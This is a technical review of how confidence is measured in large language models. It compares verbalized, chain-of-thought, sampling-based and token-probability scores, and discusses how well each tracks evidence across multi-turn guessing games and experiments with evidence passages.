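# Verbalized and token-probability confidence in large language models: which follows the evidence across a conversation

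## Four ways to read a model's confidence, and what tracking evidence requires

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Confidence estimation assigns each answer a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. A reader or another program can then use that number to decide whether to accept the answer, check it, ask for more information or pass the question to an expert. Most research on confidence estimation has looked at one prompt and one answer. In a conversation, information builds up over many turns, but some turns contain nothing useful and others contain only insistence without new evidence. A confidence score for conversations must therefore change when, and only when, the evidence changes.

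Researchers read a model's confidence in four main ways. They ask the model for a number, ask for a number after step-by-step reasoning, sample many answers and count how many agree, or compute a score from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. These readings often differ for the same answer. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated confidence does not, or the other way round.

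### Token probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user can set. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token.

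Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97. This is the probability that "Paris" comes next in the text, which is different from 97% certainty that Paris is the capital. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the claim that chocolate milk comes from brown cows. Every word fits the words around it, so every token can have a high probability even though the claim is false. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that an answer's probability is also split between different wordings, such as "Washington" and a longer phrase naming the same man.

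### How each measure works, and what it costs

Verbalized confidence is the simplest to obtain. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, show the model the question with a proposed answer and ask, "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?" The model must reply with a number from 0 to 100, which they divide by 100. This takes one short extra call and requires only text input and output, so it works with any commercial chat service.

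For chain-of-thought verbalized confidence, Zhang and colleagues keep the same question and add an instruction to analyse first and think step by step. This requires no additional access to the model, but the model has to generate the reasoning. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B, an open model trained to reason before it answers, used about 15 tokens to give an answer with a bare number and about 223 with a short reasoning budget. Their reasoning comes before the answer and can change it, whereas Zhang and colleagues fix the answer first, so the reasoning can affect only the score. The distinction between plain and chain-of-thought confidence is less clear for reasoning models. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model finishes its reasoning and its answer, then picks one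 of ten confidence classes in a new turn, the lowest being "Almost no chance".

Self-consistency needs no question about confidence at all. The experimenter draws m independent answers to the same prompt, at a temperature above 0, and computes

c = (number of sampled answers that match the answer being scored) / m

Zhang and colleagues give m = 20 as an example. The method needs only the model's text output, but the computation grows in proportion to m, and a reasoning model generates a full chain of reasoning for every sample. The method also requires deciding when two differently worded answers are the same. Podolak and Verma used a second model for this when they computed semantic entropy, a measure closely related to self-consistency. They sampled ten answers without reasoning, grouped them by meaning and measured how evenly they spread over the groups. The ten short answers took about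 218 tokens in total, roughly as many as one answer with brief reasoning.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, turns the matter into a multiple-choice question. The prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, then asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability that the model gives to the "True" option, read before the software draws any letter. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, so *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales it:

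c = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

and drops any reply in which neither word is among the top predictions. The cost is one call with one output token. The obstacle is access, since the service must reveal token probabilities and many commercial ones have not done so. A close variant, P(Sufficient), asks whether the information so far is enough to establish exactly this answer.

Sequence likelihood uses the probabilities that arise while the model writes its answer, so it costs nothing extra, though it too needs access to them. For an answer y of n tokens to a prompt x, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, each computed given everything before it:

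p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities tends to shrink as an answer gets longer. The usual correction takes the n-th root, p(y | x)^(1/n), which is the geometric mean of those probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes this family as the only confidence signal that exists by construction, since experimenters have to elicit or interpret all the others.

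Some methods combine verbalized and token-probability confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a score computed when the model is about to state a decimal confidence. The score averages the values given by the ten digits that could follow "0.", weighted by the probability the model assigns to each digit. A model that would output 0.8 most of the time and 0.5 sometimes gets a score between the two. Researchers can therefore read the same stated confidence as text or as a distribution over tokens.

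### The same answer, scored five ways

The following game imitates the city-guessing format of Zhang and colleagues, but the clues and figures are invented. A model has to name a secret city from three clues: it is in South America, it lies inland, and it stands more than 2,500 metres above sea level. The model answers "Quito". An experimenter then applies every measure to that one answer.

| Measure | Invented reading | Score |
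|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model outputs "90" | 0.90 |
| Chain-of-thought verbalized confidence | The model lists Bogotá, La Paz and Cusco as alternatives, then outputs "45" | 0.45 |
| Self-consistency | Of 20 sampled answers, 11 are Quito, 6 Bogotá and 3 La Paz | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.60 on "True", 0.20 on "False": 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Sequence likelihood | Two tokens, "Qu" at 0.50 and "ito" at 0.98: product 0.49, square root 0.70 | 0.70 |

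These figures can differ without any arithmetic error because each method measures something different. Sampling measures how much the model's answers vary. When the model reasons first, it writes out the rival cities before it states its confidence. In the sequence likelihood, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first token, because "ito" is almost certain to follow "Qu". Taking the square root then raises the figure from 0.49 to 0.70. If the model had written "Quito, Ecuador", the figure would have changed again even though the claim was the same.

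The clues fit at least four cities, so 0.90 looks too high, but one game cannot show which score is right. Judging the scores requires checking how often such answers are correct over many games.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if about 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score departs from this. Answers are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size.

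For example, a model might assign 0.9 confidence to five answers, four of them correct, and 0.6 to five others, two of them correct. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 and |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

AUROC measures whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 12 of them, ties in 10, and scores lower in 2. The AUROC is (12 + 10 / 2) / 24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

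Now suppose the score is 0.6 for all ten answers. Mean confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is 0, but every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score is calibrated on average but useless for deciding which answer to check. If instead every correct answer receives 0.95 and every wrong one 0.85, the ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but the ECE is 0.37.

A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, reasoning step by step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, answered 93.6% correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was a near-ideal 0.064. ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size, and other researchers divide the confidence scale differently, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

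### The single-turn comparison, 2022 to 2026

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic worked mainly with models trained only to predict text, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Token probabilities over lettered answer options matched accuracy well, and better in larger models. P(True) on the models' own answers was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, and usually lay near 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC.

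They also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training that uses people's preferences to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. These models looked very poorly calibrated, but a single change of temperature, to 2.5, largely fixed this on three evaluations. In another experiment, which bears directly on conversations, they trained an extra output to predict, before any answer existed, whether the model would answer correctly. This score rose when they put a relevant source text into the prompt or added useful hints to a mathematics problem. So a model's confidence can follow evidence, at least when somebody trains a component for the purpose.

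Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested stated confidence in *Just Ask for Calibration* because of the damage from RLHF and because commercial models did not provide token probabilities. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for what they called the model's conditional probability. ChatGPT's figures were 0.068 and 0.140. Tian and colleagues estimated the conditional probability by self-consistency, sampling ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. Their P(True) comparison also relied on samples. The results therefore don't show that stated numbers beat token probabilities, though readers often take them that way.

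The result has other limits. Chain-of-thought prompting did not improve the stated numbers, the findings for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed, and Claude 1 did worse with a stated number than with sampling on SciQ, a set of science questions (0.265 against 0.216). On TriviaQA, the gain for ChatGPT and GPT-4 came mostly from a change in the scale of the confidence numbers. Tian and colleagues' measure of how well confidence separates good answers from bad barely changed for ChatGPT, from 0.869 to 0.879, and fell slightly for GPT-4.

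Xiong and colleagues were more pessimistic about stated confidence after testing five models on eight datasets, most of them reasoning tasks. When simply asked for their confidence, the models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%. GPT-4 had an average AUROC of 0.627, and the other models did worse. With GPT-3.5, replacing the stated confidence of one chain-of-thought answer with the agreement among five samples raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K, but only from 0.522 to 0.656 on professional law. Methods with access to token probabilities did slightly better than stated confidence (0.605 against 0.522 in their example), so no measure was good on hard material in 2023.

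Reasoning can make a model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek R1-32B 270 questions on facts and mathematics. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. About 200 tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.72, and much longer reasoning raised it to 0.88, level with semantic entropy. On factual questions, AUROC kept improving even where accuracy did not. They conclude that the model has no hidden confidence estimate to report, and that its stated number summarizes whatever alternatives came up in the reasoning. One model's poor score without reasoning is not enough to support that conclusion. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work suggesting instead that a model forms a confidence value while writing its answer and retrieves it when it later states its confidence.

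*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the recent comparisons. The researchers ran three mid-sized open reasoning models on 17 tasks and varied the number of samples. When they took several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the majority answer. Their combined score is the unweighted average of stated confidence and self-consistency.

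| Mean AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Self-consistency, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

On average, stated confidence now beats agreement between samples, the reverse of what Xiong and colleagues found, and combining both signals over two samples beats using either one over eight. Self-consistency still led on some tasks, including law and the AIME competition problems. On AIME, it reached an AUROC of 0.826 with two samples, against 0.672 for stated confidence, though there were only 60 problems. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because stated numbers are often on the wrong scale, so their table doesn't measure calibration. It also doesn't cover token probabilities.

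Smaller studies partly fill that gap, but their results differ on which measure is best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares self-consistency, stated confidence and P(True) for gpt-4.1-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, self-consistency had the highest correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 and 0.19 for the other two), while stated confidence was best for deciding which answers to withhold. With 50 questions, all these differences are within the margin of error. On AIME, all three measures were weak, and the model gave a usable confidence number in only 3 of 50 cases.

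*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, given a minimal prompt, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. The spread of the token probabilities in a single pass separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* finds that in mathematical reasoning, single token probabilities are often close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, and that patterns over the whole chain of reasoning are more reliable. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which signal is better depends on the method of measurement, even for the same answers.

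Stated confidence from a capable reasoning model is a much better signal in 2026 than it was in 2023, but stated confidence from a small model with a bare prompt is still close to worthless. No single confidence measure is best in every setting.

### What tracking evidence requires

All these comparisons check whether the score fits the answer to a fixed question. A conversation allows a stricter test because the experimenter can vary the information given to the model and observe how the score changes. The Quito game can illustrate each of the five requirements that follow.

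The confidence score should move in the direction of the evidence. Confidence in Quito should rise if the next clue puts the city within 50 kilometres of the equator, and collapse if the clue rules out national capitals. Zhang and colleagues study the special case in which every clue helps, so confidence should keep rising. They use Kendall's tau to measure how consistently it rises. The model may also change its answer along the way. If it switches from Bogotá to Quito, its confidence in Quito may be lower than its earlier confidence in Bogotá, even though the model has gained information. The result therefore depends on whether the experimenter tracks one fixed answer or the model's current answer.

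A confidence score should stay the same when a turn adds no information. For example, learning that the city has roads rules out no candidates, because they all have roads. Zhang and colleagues call such a turn a placebo hint. The test is necessary because a score that simply rose with every turn would appear to track the evidence in any game where all the clues help.

Pressure without evidence should not move the score either, but whether a remark counts as evidence depends on who is speaking. In the guessing game the user knows the secret, so "I doubt it's Quito" from that user is a strong clue and should lower confidence. The same words from a bystander who has seen only the same three clues add no evidence, and repeating them more forcefully doesn't change that. Outside a laboratory, it can be unclear whether a doubtful user knows something relevant. Xiong and colleagues gave models misleading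 suggestions and treated an unchanged answer as a sign of confidence. With GPT-3.5, this method ranked answers slightly less well on average than plain resampling did (an AUROC of 0.696 against 0.730).

Confidence should also match accuracy at each turn, not only over the whole conversation. If accuracy over many games is 0.2 after the first clue, 0.5 after the second and 0.8 after the third, a constant score of 0.5 has the right overall mean but is 0.3 too high at the start and 0.3 too low at the end. InfoECE, the calibration measure that Zhang and colleagues devised for dialogues, detects these errors by comparing confidence with accuracy separately at each stage. The constant score would still pass any test with placebo hints or empty pressure, because it never changes.

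Finally, the reading should stay the same when only the form of the question changes. Asking for a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a score out of 100, or swapping the letters of "True" and "False", does not change the evidence about Quito. Tian and colleagues found that confidence can be sensitive to how it is requested. On SciQ, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.234 when it gave its answer and confidence together and 0.340 when the request for confidence came in a second turn. Some changes in wording, however, change the question itself. After three clues, a lucky guess of Quito deserves a yes to "Is Quito correct?" but a no to "Do the clues establish that it can only be Quito?"

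## Hints that carry no information, and the same clues as a summary

Placebo hints, which carry no information, help separate the effect of new information from the effect of an extra turn. Zhang and colleagues used them in two guessing games, in which a model tries to name a secret from a series of hints, each made up of a question and its answer. In 20Q the secret is a thing, and in GUESS it is a city.

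### The placebo experiment

The researchers compared three states of the same dialogue. In the baseline state, the model has seen the hints up to turn i − 1. In the original state, it has also seen the real hint from turn i. In the placebo state, a hint that carries no information replaces the real one, so the conversation is as long as in the original state. The model answers in each state, and each measure scores that answer.

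There were 30 placebos for GUESS and 26 for 20Q. The GUESS placebos ask about things almost every city has, such as roads, schools and shops, and the answer is always yes. Some of the 20Q placebos are true of anything ("Is it what it is?"), and others have nothing to do with the secret, such as whether the Moon is larger than the Sun.

These placebos differ from real hints in more than how much information they carry. GUESS allows open questions, such as which continent the city is in, so a yes-or-no question about roads also changes the format. A question about the Moon is out of place in a game about household objects. A few placebos give a little information, since a city with public transport and entertainment venues is slightly less likely to be tiny. The experiment is still a much better test than checking whether confidence rises over the conversation, but a small shift after a placebo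 could have several causes.

Five measures, four models and two games give 40 comparisons for each kind of hint. Real hints changed confidence significantly (p < 0.05) in 27 of them, and placebos did so in 18. If placebos had no effect, chance would produce about two significant results in 40, so placebos do affect confidence scores. These counts include changes in either direction, so a sharp drop in confidence after a helpful hint counts toward the 27.

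### How well each measure separates hints from filler

Subtracting the shift after a placebo from the shift after a real hint gives a fairer comparison. Whatever an extra turn does by itself is present in both shifts and cancels out. Zhang and colleagues do not report this difference, but it follows by arithmetic from their average confidence scores. For P(Sufficient) on GUESS, the calculation looks like this, on a scale of 0 to 100:

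| P(Sufficient) on GUESS | Baseline | After placebo | After real hint | Real shift minus placebo shift (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.18 | 45.88 (+1.70) | 54.02 (+9.84) | 8.14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.27 | 2.97 (−11.30) | 27.58 (+13.31) | 24.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.38 | 20.04 (−21.34) | 45.77 (+4.39) | 25.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.96 | 53.16 (−11.80) | 51.98 (−12.98) | −1.18 |
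| Mean (arithmetic) | 41.20 | 30.51 (−10.69) | 44.84 (+3.64) | 14.33 |

The same arithmetic for all five measures, averaged over the four models and rounded at the end, gives:

| Mean shift in points (arithmetic) | 20Q, placebo | 20Q, real hint | 20Q, difference | GUESS, placebo | GUESS, real hint | GUESS, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | −1.9 | +2.6 | 4.4 | −0.1 | +2.4 | 2.4 |
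| Chain-of-thought verbalized confidence | −0.7 | +3.4 | 4.1 | −0.2 | +5.7 | 5.9 |
| Self-consistency | +0.8 | +1.7 | 0.8 | −1.8 | +9.8 | 11.6 |
| P(True) | −3.9 | +0.5 | 4.4 | +5.6 | +14.1 | 8.4 |
| P(Sufficient) | −3.9 | +12.5 | 16.4 | −10.7 | +3.6 | 14.3 |

P(Sufficient) has the largest difference between real hints and placebos in both games. About three quarters of that difference comes from rises after real hints on 20Q, and about the same share comes from falls after placebos on GUESS. Ranked only by the rise after real hints, P(Sufficient) is fourth of the five measures on GUESS, behind P(True), self-consistency and chain-of-thought confidence.

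Chain-of-thought confidence changes little, but the direction of its changes is the most dependable. It is the only measure that rose after the real hint for every model in both games and always ended higher after a real hint than after a placebo. Self-consistency is the least dependable across games, since it separates real hints from placebos well on GUESS but hardly at all on 20Q.

The averages over four models hide wide variation. The difference for P(Sufficient) ranges from 28.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B on 20Q to −1.2 for Qwen2.5-72B on GUESS. For Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the experiment, P(Sufficient) has the smallest difference of all five measures in both games. Four models from two families are too few to show whether this is specific to one model or happens as models get larger.

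### Scores near the ceiling

Comparing measures by how many points they shift favours those that start low. For Llama-3.1-70B on 20Q, P(True) starts at 95.5 and can rise by at most 4.5 points, while P(Sufficient) starts at 20.0 and can rise by up to 80.

Converting the scores to odds shows how much this can matter. On GUESS, a real hint raises P(True) for Llama-3.1-70B from 88.2 to 95.2, a gain of 7.0 points. The odds rise from about 7.4 to 1 to 19.7 to 1, or by a factor of 2.6. P(Sufficient) gains 13.3 points, from 14.3 to 27.6, but its odds rise only by a factor of 2.3. By points P(Sufficient) responded almost twice as strongly, while by odds P(True) responded slightly more. (Odds calculated from averages are only a rough guide to what happened in individual dialogues.)

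Llama-3.1-70B's starting score of 88 was still far too high, because the model gave the right city less than a fifth of the time over these dialogues. A confidence measure is of little use in a conversation if it has no room to rise when good evidence arrives.

### Shifts in the wrong direction

P(True) rose the most after a placebo, a hint with no information. For Qwen2.5-72B on GUESS, the placebo raised it by 14.6 points, about half the 29.3-point rise after the real hint. For Llama-3.1-8B, the placebo raised it by 11.8 points and the real hint by only 9.7, so a rise in P(True) in that game does not show that a hint was useful.

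Zhang and colleagues conclude that turn count distorts P(True), especially on GUESS. On 20Q, placebos had the opposite effect, lowering P(True) by 3.9 points on average and by 12.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. Turn count alone can't explain both results. The two sets of placebos are very different, and a plausible question about roads may affect P(True) differently from a question about whether blue is a kind of sound.

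Verbalized confidence has the opposite problem. For Qwen2.5-7B on GUESS, it fell by 9.3 points after a real hint, from 68.9 to 59.6, but by only 1.1 points after a placebo, so the content of the real hint must have lowered it.

Confidence can correctly fall after a real hint. Suppose a model gives Quito a probability of 0.4 and six other cities 0.1 each. If the next hint rules out Quito, each of the six rises to 1/6, so the model's best guess is less probable than before even though the model has more information. If the hint confirms Quito, its probability rises to 1. The best guess's average probability over the two cases is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5, which is higher than the original 0.4. In general, individual hints can lower a well-calibrated model's confidence in its current best answer, but the average over many games can't fall.

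The fall in average confidence may partly correct initial confidence that was too high. Qwen2.5-7B was right in about 13% of its guesses on GUESS, so dropping from 69 to 60 brought its confidence a little closer to its accuracy. Even so, the user sees confidence fall as the evidence for the answer gets stronger.

### Whether P(Sufficient) follows the evidence

In the conference abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe P(Sufficient) as "robustly tracking evidence accumulation". In another version of the abstract, they are more cautious and write that the task remains far from solved. Their main argument for robust tracking is that P(Sufficient) often falls after a placebo. For Llama-3.1-70B on GUESS, it dropped from 14.3 to 3.0, which they read as a penalty for an uninformative turn.

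But an ideal score would not have moved. P(Sufficient) is meant to measure whether the clues establish the answer, and adding a useless fact cannot make them prove less. A lower score could be right if the model had switched to a worse answer, but a hint about roads gives it no reason to switch.

P(Sufficient) is the least steady measure after a placebo. Its average shift, ignoring direction, is 7.7 points across the eight combinations of model and game, compared with 6.0 for P(True), 3.3 for self-consistency, 2.8 for verbalized confidence and 2.0 for chain-of-thought confidence. A measure that barely responds to anything will also be steady, so this ranking alone shouldn't decide which measure is best. It does show that falling after a placebo is a separate behaviour from following evidence.

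The placebo's position may also explain the drop in P(Sufficient). Zhang and colleagues always put the placebo in the last turn, just before the request for a score. The model may be giving too much weight to the most recent hint, and "insufficient" is a natural reply to an obviously useless one. Moving the same placebo to an earlier turn would test this. If P(Sufficient) no longer fell, that would mean it reflects the quality of the last hint more than the total evidence.

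Qwen2.5-72B on GUESS is the strongest counterexample to Zhang and colleagues' general description, in which P(Sufficient) falls or stays flat after a placebo and rises after an informative hint. The score fell by 11.8 points after the placebo and by 13.0 after the real hint, a similar drop whether or not the extra turn contained information.

That entry looks suspicious. P(Sufficient) reached a Kendall's tau of 0.84 for this model and game, which is hard to reconcile with an average fall of 13 points after a real hint. The value after the real hint, 51.98, is also exactly the baseline value for P(True) in the row above. The match could be a copying error or a coincidence. Excluding Qwen2.5-72B would raise the mean difference on GUESS from 14.3 points to 19.5 over the remaining three models.

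A fall in the score can still be useful in practice. If a program uses the score to decide whether to ask another question, wrongly lowering it leads to one unnecessary question, while wrongly raising it could lead the program to act on a bad guess. P(Sufficient) mostly makes the first mistake, which is less harmful. The evidence supports saying that it separates real hints from filler better than the other measures for three of the four models, but not that it does so "robustly".

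### Irrelevant material outside the guessing games

The placebo experiment lets the model answer again in each state, so part of any shift may come from a new answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) ruled this out by holding the reasoning fixed. They took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set, cut off the last 64 tokens, and inserted a request to choose one of ten confidence classes. They varied only the material before the problem.

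The model almost always chose one of the top two classes, so Rodionov and colleagues report how often it chose the highest, "Almost certain". It did so more often when the problem followed text that could not make the mathematics more likely to be right. The figure was 62.0% of traces with nothing in front of the problem, 68.0% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare, and 90.4% with 16,000 tokens. When the chat contained an earlier, unrelated problem instead, it was 78.4%. When they kept only the first half of the reasoning, the figure rose from 38.0% without extra text to 57.8% with 16,000 tokens.

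The effect is smaller than the percentages make it look. The top two classes stand for probabilities of 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0. Using the midpoint of each class, moving 28% of the traces from the lower class to the higher raises mean confidence by only about 0.03. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99, the model mostly answered 98 or 99. The direction of the effect is consistent, and McNemar tests, which compare paired results for the same problems, support it for the numeric version. But the evidence comes from one model, and the change in probability is close in size to the small placebo shifts in verbalized confidence in the guessing games.

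The extra text had a larger effect on behaviour. When Rodionov and colleagues let the model continue from nearly finished reasoning, it stopped within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without extra text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. With the extra text, the model also used fewer words that usually introduce a second check, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Filler can therefore affect confidence by cutting short the checking that would have lowered it, which matters most for confidence measures that depend on reasoning.

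Ordinary follow-up questions have less consistent effects. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three commercial models a question and then sent four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. By the fifth turn, stated confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro (+0.1) and GPT-5.2 (+0.7). Only Claude's drop was significant, and most of it came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%.

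That experiment is weak evidence. It used only 15 questions per model, and confidence on factual and technical questions was already between 98% and 100%. The calibration results are also implausible. Gemini's ECE supposedly fell from 0.327 to 0.005 by the second attempt when it received the same question again in a fresh chat, which contains nothing that could improve calibration. In *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), even a bare request to answer again lowered Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence by 0.10 but raised its sequence likelihood by 0.14.

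### The same clues as a summary

A placebo adds a turn without adding information. Zhang and colleagues ran the reverse test by having the hints at each stage condensed into a statement or two, with instructions to keep every key attribute and add nothing. The models then answered from this summary in a single prompt, and the researchers compared the results with those from the full dialogue.

Accuracy in the guessing games hardly changed when the model read the clues as a summary instead of over several turns. On 20Q, it rose from 25.0% to 27.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 33.9% to 32.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. Zhang and colleagues report a mean absolute difference of less than one percentage point. There was good reason to expect a larger difference, because *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports average drops of 30–40%, for both strong and weak models, when a task's instructions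 arrive in pieces over several turns.

They suggest that the games escape the problem because they involve no complicated arithmetic. The format may matter as well. The dialogues are fixed in advance and contain only questions and hints, not the model's earlier guesses. A wrong city guessed at turn 2 therefore can't influence the answer at turn 6, as it could in a real conversation. This makes the stable accuracy weak evidence that conversations are harmless, but the stability also makes the confidence comparison much cleaner.

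Confidence did change, sometimes by a lot. These are the examples that Zhang and colleagues give:

| Model and game | Measure | Full dialogue | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 20Q | P(Sufficient) | 63.13 | 13.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 20Q | P(Sufficient) | 34.80 | 15.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GUESS | P(True) | 80.66 | 51.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GUESS | Verbalized confidence | 87.33 | 72.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GUESS | Verbalized confidence | 80.63 | 87.65 |
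| Llama-3.1-70B, GUESS | Chain-of-thought verbalized confidence | 84.43 | 90.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20Q | Self-consistency | 42.70 | 49.04 |

Verbalized confidence fell for the smaller Llama model when it was given a summary, and rose for the larger one without a noticeable gain in accuracy. Self-consistency was comparatively stable, which makes sense because it depends only on the answers and doesn't change if the summary leads to the same spread of guesses.

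P(Sufficient) fell consistently when the same hints were rewritten as a summary, and the drops were large enough to seriously challenge the idea that it measures evidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on 20Q, the rewrite lowered the score by 49.9 points, more than twice the 20.9 points that a real hint had added for the same model and game.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the summary removes cues in the turn structure that P(Sufficient) relies on. A list of eight answered questions may look like more information than one sentence with the same content. The summaries may also have lost details. A missing detail could make a second candidate possible again without changing the best guess, which would justify a lower P(Sufficient) at the same accuracy. Checking whether each summary rules out the same candidates as the original hints would show whether this happened.

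Qwen2.5-7B was right about 25% of the time on 20Q. Its P(Sufficient) score was about 38 points too high with the dialogue and about 12 points too low with the summary, so the lower score was closer to the model's actual accuracy.

The appendix to the paper compares calibration in the two formats, and its figures for P(Sufficient) do not match the main results. These are the InfoECE values for the full dialogues:

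| P(Sufficient), full dialogue | Main results | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20Q | 41.08 | 6.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GUESS | 35.17 | 3.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 20Q | 13.05 | 40.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GUESS | 5.27 | 34.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GUESS | 28.32 | 27.51 |

The figures fit much better if the labels of the two Llama models were swapped in the appendix, though 6.99 and 13.05 would still disagree. The P(True) results support this explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B on GUESS, mean P(True) was 80.66 with the dialogue and 51.58 with the summary, while accuracy was about 14.5%, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are about 66 and 37 points. The appendix lists InfoECE values of 66.07 and 36.87 under Llama-3.1-70B instead.

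The labels matter because Zhang and colleagues conclude from them that summaries worsen the calibration of P(Sufficient) in smaller models, which they say depend on the structure of the conversation, and improve it in larger ones. With the Llama labels swapped, the small model improves on 20Q (from 40.29 to 9.81) and the large one gets worse (from 6.99 to 24.57). Qwen2.5-72B still improves on GUESS (from 27.51 to 2.55), so there is no longer a pattern by size. A simpler explanation fits the corrected figures: summaries lower P(Sufficient), which improves calibration where the score was too high and worsens it where the score was already about right.

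## Supporting, contradicting and irrelevant evidence

Every real hint in the guessing games is true, so the games can't show how confidence responds to wrong evidence. Two studies test this by asking a model the same question with and without an accompanying passage. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, wrote passages that support the correct answer, contradict it or have nothing to do with it. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, used documents from a search system and set out rules for how uncertainty should change. Both studies use single questions rather than conversations, but they also test whether confidence follows the evidence.

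### Evidence types and Bayesian assumptions

Kim and colleagues start from Bayesian epistemology, which treats a belief as a probability that evidence should revise. They write H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and θ for background knowledge, and test four assumptions:

- Confirmation: E supports H exactly when it raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ).
- Disconfirmation: E counts against H exactly when it lowers that probability, so that P(H | E, θ) < P(H | θ).
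- Irrelevance: E has no bearing on H exactly when the probability stays the same, so that P(H | E, θ) = P(H | θ).
- Evidence power: E′ is stronger support than E″ exactly when it makes H more probable, so that P(H | E′, θ) > P(H | E″, θ).

The questions come from SciQ, TriviaQA and GSM8K. Each has a passage that explains or supports the answer. The researchers call this passage golden evidence, and they made five altered versions of it. Their example question asks which organelles animal cells use to convert food into energy, and the answer is mitochondria.

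| Evidence | How the researchers made it | Example | Assumption at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | The original passage | Animals use mitochondria | Confirmation |
| Incomplete | About half the sentences removed | An animal that needs energy eats food | Confirmation |
| Conflicting | Every sentence replaced by a false counterpart | Animals use chloroplasts | Disconfirmation |
| Contradictory | The original plus false versions of half its sentences | Mitochondria, then chloroplasts | Confirmation and disconfirmation together |
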